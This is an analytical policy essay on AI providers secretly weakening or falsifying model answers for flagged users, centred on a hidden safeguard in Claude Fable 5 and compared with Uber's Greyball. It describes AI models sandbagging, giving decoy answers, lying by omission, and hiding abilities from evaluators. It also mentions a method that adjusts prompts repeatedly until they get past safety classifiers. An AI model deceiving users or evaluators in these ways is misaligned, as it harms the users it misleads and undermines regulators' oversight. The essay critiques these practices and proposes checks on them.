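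Shah would have recovered nothing even without that term. The judge found that Zimbabwe's central bank had acted mainly on its own earlier concerns about him. HSBC couldn't have foreseen that delaying two payments would lead to the seizure, and Shah could have avoided trouble by paying Kabra from other funds. If HSBC had lied to him, he might have been able to claim for deceit without proving that the loss was foreseeable, but he would still have had to prove that the lie caused it.

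Shah did win one point that could matter to business users of AI. HSBC relied on standard terms that excluded losses caused by governments and indirect losses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, the bank had to prove that these terms were reasonable, but it called no evidence. The High Court therefore refused to enforce them, even though Shah was a sophisticated businessman who admitted he hadn't read his banking contracts.

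### If the flagged user is a competitor

Anthropic may be right to flag a start-up that uses Claude to build a rival language model, because its terms forbid this. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the consumer terms, which ban using the service "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The post describes this wording as so broad that it could restrict any kind of AI research. Breaking the terms might let Anthropic close the start-up's account or sue, but it doesn't obviously let Anthropic keep charging full price for answers it deliberately makes worse.

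mkotlikov worries about ordinary software companies as well. Anthropic's Cowork, a general assistant for office work, now competes with Harvey and Legora, two companies that build legal tools on Claude. If Anthropic extended hidden limits to every product it competed with, it could weaken its own customers' products without their knowledge. Nothing suggests that it has done so, and the hidden safeguard covered only frontier AI development.

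American antitrust law generally doesn't require a company to help its rivals. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) but kept the narrow exception from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a dominant ski company had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor. A provider that openly refuses to help build competing models is therefore fairly safe from antitrust claims. Anthropic's rivals would also have to show that it had monopoly power or was dangerously close to it, which would be hard while OpenAI and Google sell competing models.

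A provider takes a greater legal risk by deceiving competitors than by refusing to help them. Microsoft gave software developers tools for the programming language Java and led them to believe that programs made with them would run on different operating systems, when some would run properly only on Windows. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court held that this deception helped Microsoft protect its monopoly illegally. An AI provider with the necessary market power would be doing something similar if it gave rival developers deliberately bad advice about training models.

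A court would also ask whether the conduct harmed competition as a whole or only one company. The provider could offer a safety justification, but its rivals would answer that a visible refusal would have withheld the same help. The secrecy weakens the argument that the rivals could have used another model, since they didn't know they needed to. If they won, they could recover three times their damages.

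Similar questions arise under European competition law for companies with a dominant position. The rules on agreements between companies are stricter in both places, so two providers that secretly agreed to give a third weaker answers could break the law even if neither was dominant.

A competitor might also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these claims to businesses whose sales or reputation suffered because of the advertising. It said a business misled by its supplier into buying an inferior product can't use the Act. A start-up that bought Fable 5 and received bad advice therefore couldn't sue on that basis. A rival provider that had never used the model might have a better claim if it could show that Anthropic's launch post won over customers who would otherwise have bought the rival's model.

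## Who decides when a model may mislead, and who checks?

AI providers currently decide when their models may mislead users, and usually nobody outside the company checks. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules against misleading users, but those rules mostly describe how the model should behave, and a provider can also change an answer with software outside the model. Several regulators could demand the records of a hidden policy if they suspected one. But no regulator is known to receive a full list of such policies, so a hidden policy would most likely become public through an employee leak.

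### The rules that providers give their models

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document called a constitution, published in January 2026. Under its most relevant clause, which Forethought quotes, Claude should either help "to the best of its ability" or make its shortcomings clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, so the clause rules out silent degradation almost by definition. Anthropic also writes that Claude should basically never lie to the people it talks to, which rules out decoys. Claude may refuse, and it doesn't always have to explain why.

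OpenAI leaves more room for its models to mislead. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule headed "Do not lie". The rule covers untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. But the rule is a default that OpenAI, a deployer or the user can override with an explicit instruction.

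OpenAI also makes an exception for dangerous information and confidential instructions. It ranks the model's options from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a misleading omission, an outright lie, and revealing the secret. Lying therefore makes sense only where a refusal would give something away. For example, an attacker could guess a secret piece by piece and learn from each refusal that he had guessed right.

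In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tries to confirm that three chemicals combine into a weapon, and in the approved reply the model claims not to know of any such use. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and prefers it to a refusal. Nothing else in either company's published rules comes as close to permitting a model to mislead a suspected abuser. The reply is much milder than a decoy, because the model only pretends to know less than it does and supplies no false recipe. It could still hurt an innocent person. A chemistry teacher who asked about the same three chemicals in her storeroom might wrongly conclude that they are safe together.

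OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, said the document had been reorganised around five values, including honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, so the default against lying and its exceptions have probably survived in some form.

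Microsoft's rules are at an earlier stage. The company put its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers its own models, out for public consultation, and for now the code does not bind any product. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that should guide the company's model development from 2027. The draft's main aim is to keep people in control of very advanced AI, which is a separate question from whether a company may use its own control over a model to mislead a customer.

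### A switch outside the model

The model is only one part of the system a customer deals with. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product". The product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement.

Fable 5 showed that Anthropic could weaken flagged answers at runtime without changing the constitution, even though it had trained Claude not to sandbag. The company could argue that the constitution governs what Claude chooses to do, and that Claude did not choose to weaken these answers. That may be true, but it would do little to reassure a customer who read the constitution as a description of what she was buying.

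*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* compares this with a standard worry in AI safety, a model that secretly works against its user. A well-controlled model can do the same on its company's behalf, and the user can't tell the difference. (The post is careful to add that weakening competitors' answers is far from scheming against humanity.)

OpenAI has promised never to use system messages (its standing instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity or related principles in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise may not cover a steering vector or a retrained add-on, which work without instructions. It doesn't cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

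Forethought proposes that providers close the gap themselves, starting with a pledge not to use undisclosed changes that degrade or alter answers for some users. Any disclosure should be prominent, not hidden in an obscure section of a model's documentation. The pledge would have legal force because, if a provider broke it, the FTC could point to an express false promise and wouldn't have to prove what users had inferred. Company lawyers will see this too, and may insist on many exceptions. A provider could also withdraw the pledge before making a change it wanted to hide.

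The second proposal is a "system spec", a public description of how the whole deployed system behaves. A provider could instead declare that its existing rules apply equally to the model and the rest of the system, which would be shorter and harder to evade. Providers adjust their classifiers every few weeks, so they would have to keep updating a full system spec. They could also fill it with phrases such as "we may adapt responses for safety", which would permit almost anything.

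Forethought also thinks that employees should feel as free to report a hidden change as they would to report a breach of the model's published rules. This works only if someone knows about the change and is willing to risk their job to report it. A provider can apply a change to very few users and remove it quickly, so few people may know about it.

Forethought expects outside verification to eventually replace these voluntary measures. It would be stronger than any of them, but auditors would need to see the provider's settings and logs, because testing the model from outside won't be enough. If a safeguard affected 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's, someone who sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have only about a 26% chance of triggering it. With 10,000 requests the chance is 95%, but the tester would then have to notice about three slightly weak answers. If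 the safeguard applied only to certain accounts, the tester might never trigger it.

OpenAI's own tests have a similar limitation. The company has released a small set of representative scenarios for checking its models against the Model Spec. A model could pass every scenario while a classifier altered its answers to questions not in the set.

### What happened with Uber's Greyball

For about three years, Uber, the ride-hailing company, ran a secret system for misleading suspected rule-breakers. The New York Times revealed it in March 2017, using documents and interviews with four current and former employees.

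The system belonged to a programme called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service". Part of its original purpose was to stop attackers from using the app to find Uber's drivers, after taxi drivers had attacked Uber's drivers in some countries. When Uber tagged an account "Greyball", the app could show its user imaginary cars or no cars.

Uber then used Greyball against public officials. In cities where its service was illegal or restricted, inspectors ordered rides to catch drivers. Uber's staff looked for people who often opened the app near government offices, and checked whether a user's credit card came from a police credit union. They also visited electronics shops to find the serial numbers of the cheap phones inspectors were likely to buy. Uber gave managers in more than a dozen countries a playbook of these methods.

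Uber's legal team had approved Greyball. At least 50 or 60 people inside the company knew about it, and some doubted that it was legal or ethical. An inspector in Portland, Oregon, had failed to get a ride in 2014 while a newspaper filmed him, but nobody outside Uber understood why until the leak.

Five days after the article appeared, Uber banned the use of Greyball against local regulators. Portland's investigators found that the company had tagged 17 accounts and blocked 29 ride requests from city inspectors. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, but no charges over Greyball are known. London's transport authority cited the company's explanations of Greyball as one reason for refusing to renew Uber's licence in September 2017. A court granted Uber a shorter licence the following year.

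An AI provider's situation is uncomfortably close to Uber's. Both companies start with a list of people who seem to be breaking the terms of service and a sensible reason not to warn them. Uber had to work to identify its inspectors, but an AI provider might mislead one by accident, because an official testing whether a model helps with dangerous requests has to send it dangerous requests. If the model returned a decoy, the official could conclude that the model was too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic has raised the same concern about models that hide their abilities without being told to, since a company that underestimated a model might release it without adequate safeguards.

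No AI provider is known to have used a hidden safeguard against regulators. But Uber's Greyball program shows that approval by a company's own lawyers is a weak check, and that dozens of employees can keep a secret for years even when they are uneasy about it.

### Would a regulator find out now?

The largest providers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which explain how they test for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they will add. These documents are mostly about whether a safeguard is strong enough, so a decoy that stopped an attacker could count as a success.

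California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to have such a framework. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A provider that said it refused all requests for help with biological weapons but actually sent decoys could well break this rule. It would argue that its statement fell under the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

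The rule is narrow. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A decoy that left the clinic's software open to thieves would fall far below that threshold. Developers must also report some incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, but they have no matching duty to report that they made a model deceive its users.

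A provider could lawfully keep a decoy policy out of its published framework, because SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect public safety or their own cybersecurity. They must describe and justify any redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This seems a reasonable compromise for concealing what triggers a safeguard, but it would be a poor excuse for hiding that the safeguard exists.

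SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To qualify, they must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who had helped to weaken code reviews would probably fall outside these rules. California's general whistleblower law would serve her better, because it protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state or federal law, including consumer law, to a government agency. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper, as Greyball's sources did.

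New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The staff of a permanent office could learn to ask better questions than a prosecutor who sees one case a year, but this law too is mainly about catastrophic harm.

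The EU's AI Office has the most useful powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a provider that gives it misleading information. Companies that signed the safety part of the EU's code of practice also send it reports on their safeguards against the most serious risks. A hidden limit on biology help would probably belong in such a report, but one meant only to slow down competitors probably wouldn't.

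European whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same date. It can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

A regulator with a tip could probably confirm a hidden policy, but without a tip it would need luck to find one. The simplest improvement would be to ask each large provider every year to list every rule under which it secretly gives some users worse or false answers, and to report how often each rule applied. Lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, so a provider would have good reason to answer truthfully.

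### When a government wants the answers changed

Forethought warns that once providers can secretly alter answers, governments may press them to alter answers for other purposes, as governments have pressed social networks to hide or promote posts. Nothing suggests that officials asked for Fable 5's hidden limits, which Anthropic said were meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers.

American law forbids officials to coerce a company into suppressing speech for them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The difficulty is proof. In *Murthy v. Missouri* the same year, the Court turned away people who said that officials had pressed social networks to restrict their posts, largely because they couldn't link the restrictions to the officials. Those people at least knew that their posts had disappeared. Someone with a secretly weakened answer has nothing to link to anyone.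 (A provider that follows an official's instructions may also become a state agent, which matters if the user is later prosecuted.)

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised users of its own products further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws. A provider could extend this to informal requests by publishing how many it receives from each government and how many it follows. A government could still forbid it to publish some of these figures, so it is safer never to build a general tool for secretly altering answers. The provider can then truthfully tell an official that it has no such tool.

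### Who answers for a deployer's product?

Many people use a provider's model through another company's product. ACT, the trade group for small software companies, sensibly proposes that responsibility should fall on the company that made or controlled the misleading claim, chose or changed the system's objective, and had the knowledge and ability to prevent the deception.

If a provider secretly weakens a model, all of this suggests that the provider is accountable. A small company that sells a code-review tool built on the model may not know about the change. OpenAI notes in its 2025 Spec that developers may not know that it has added system messages to their conversations, or what those messages contain. But if the company learns of the restriction and still advertises full-strength reviews, it is making a misleading claim itself.

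The deployer might also want to mislead users. An online shop could tell its chatbot to give suspected fraudsters a false delivery date. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to hide which company's technology it uses, and the model complies by claiming not to know. OpenAI warns that misleading people this way may break its usage policies, but it doesn't want the model to enforce truthfulness. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is stricter. Deployers can limit what Claude helps with but can't turn it against its users, and Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

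ACT would hold a provider liable for a deployer's deception only if the provider knew or intended that the deployer would use its tool to deceive customers. That standard is fair for an ordinary chatbot. A provider that sold a ready-made decoy feature would know that deployers would use it to deceive people.

### What a policy would have to settle

A provider that still wanted to mislead some users would first have to decide which ones. "People who break our terms" is far too broad, as Greyball showed, and Anthropic's terms are wide enough to cover much ordinary AI research. A better policy would list a few serious harms and exclude commercial rivalry. It would also exclude any subject on which a false answer could injure someone, which rules out most decoys about chemicals or medicine. Official testers would need separate access with the deception switched off.

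Whoever approves the policy shouldn't be responsible for the product's sales or launch date, and should have to explain in writing why a visible block wouldn't be enough. Britain's rules on undercover policing are a useful example. A senior officer has to authorise the operation, the authorisation normally lasts 12 months, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve anything longer. A hidden safeguard could expire in the same way unless the provider showed new evidence that it was working. Six months would be long enough for a model that the provider may replace within a year.

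The log should record the request, the classifier's score, the model version and what the safeguard changed. Ideally the provider would also generate the answer the user would have received without the safeguard, and keep both answers. This would cost little if the safeguard rarely triggers, and it would spare an innocent user most of the difficulty of proving what she had lost. Doing this for requests about biological weapons would be a bad idea, because the log would become a collection of working instructions.

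An auditor shouldn't rely on a model's explanation of why it answered as it did, because the explanation can misrepresent the real cause. Anthropic found this when Claude 3 Sonnet denied that it could draw.

With proper logs, measuring mistakes is fairly easy. Suppose a safeguard secretly weakens 10,000 answers a month, and independent reviewers check 400 at random and find that 40 went to people who were doing nothing wrong. The error rate is then about 10%, give or take three percentage points, so roughly 700 to 1,300 misleading answers a month go to innocent people. The policy should state in advance how many such mistakes would end the practice.

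Appeal is the hardest part, because people can't contest a decision they don't know about. American wiretap law handles a similar problem with delayed notice. The police must tell the target within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. An AI provider could also notify flagged users after a delay. This might satisfy a hobbyist who wasted an evening, but the clinic would have spent three months with a security hole in its software. Providers could also let people prove in advance that their work is legitimate, then exempt them or tell them about each restriction. That would help established laboratories more than a programmer working alone.

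### A complete ban or a narrow exception

The best argument for a complete ban is that people could tell when a company had broken it. An employee who found a hidden safeguard would know it was forbidden without having to judge whether it fell within an approved category. A ban would also protect the trust of users whom the provider never flags. It would seldom force a provider to help an abuser, since the provider can always refuse.

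The drawback is that attackers learn from refusals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method published by the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly adjusts a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. The method found general ways past Anthropic's classifiers. Supporters of an exception can also cite Anthropic's claim that hidden safeguards catch fewer innocent people. They can argue, too, that a ban might tempt providers to pass off deliberate weakening as routine tuning.

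The post ends with comments its writer got from Fable itself. They described narrow, rarely triggered degradation as "defensible" if the company disclosed the policy, but also called for firm limits on its scope, independent audits and a way for verified users to learn when it affected them. The model had processed press coverage of the dispute, so this is hardly independent testimony, but the conditions are sensible.

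The case for banning decoy answers is much stronger. They can injure people, no known provider has needed them, and a refusal withholds the same dangerous information. Whether to ban silent degradation is harder to decide. A provider should have to show an outside reviewer how many more attacks silent degradation stops than a visible block does, and how many innocent people it misleads. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have failed such a review on its purpose alone, because Anthropic was using it partly to enforce a ban on competing products.
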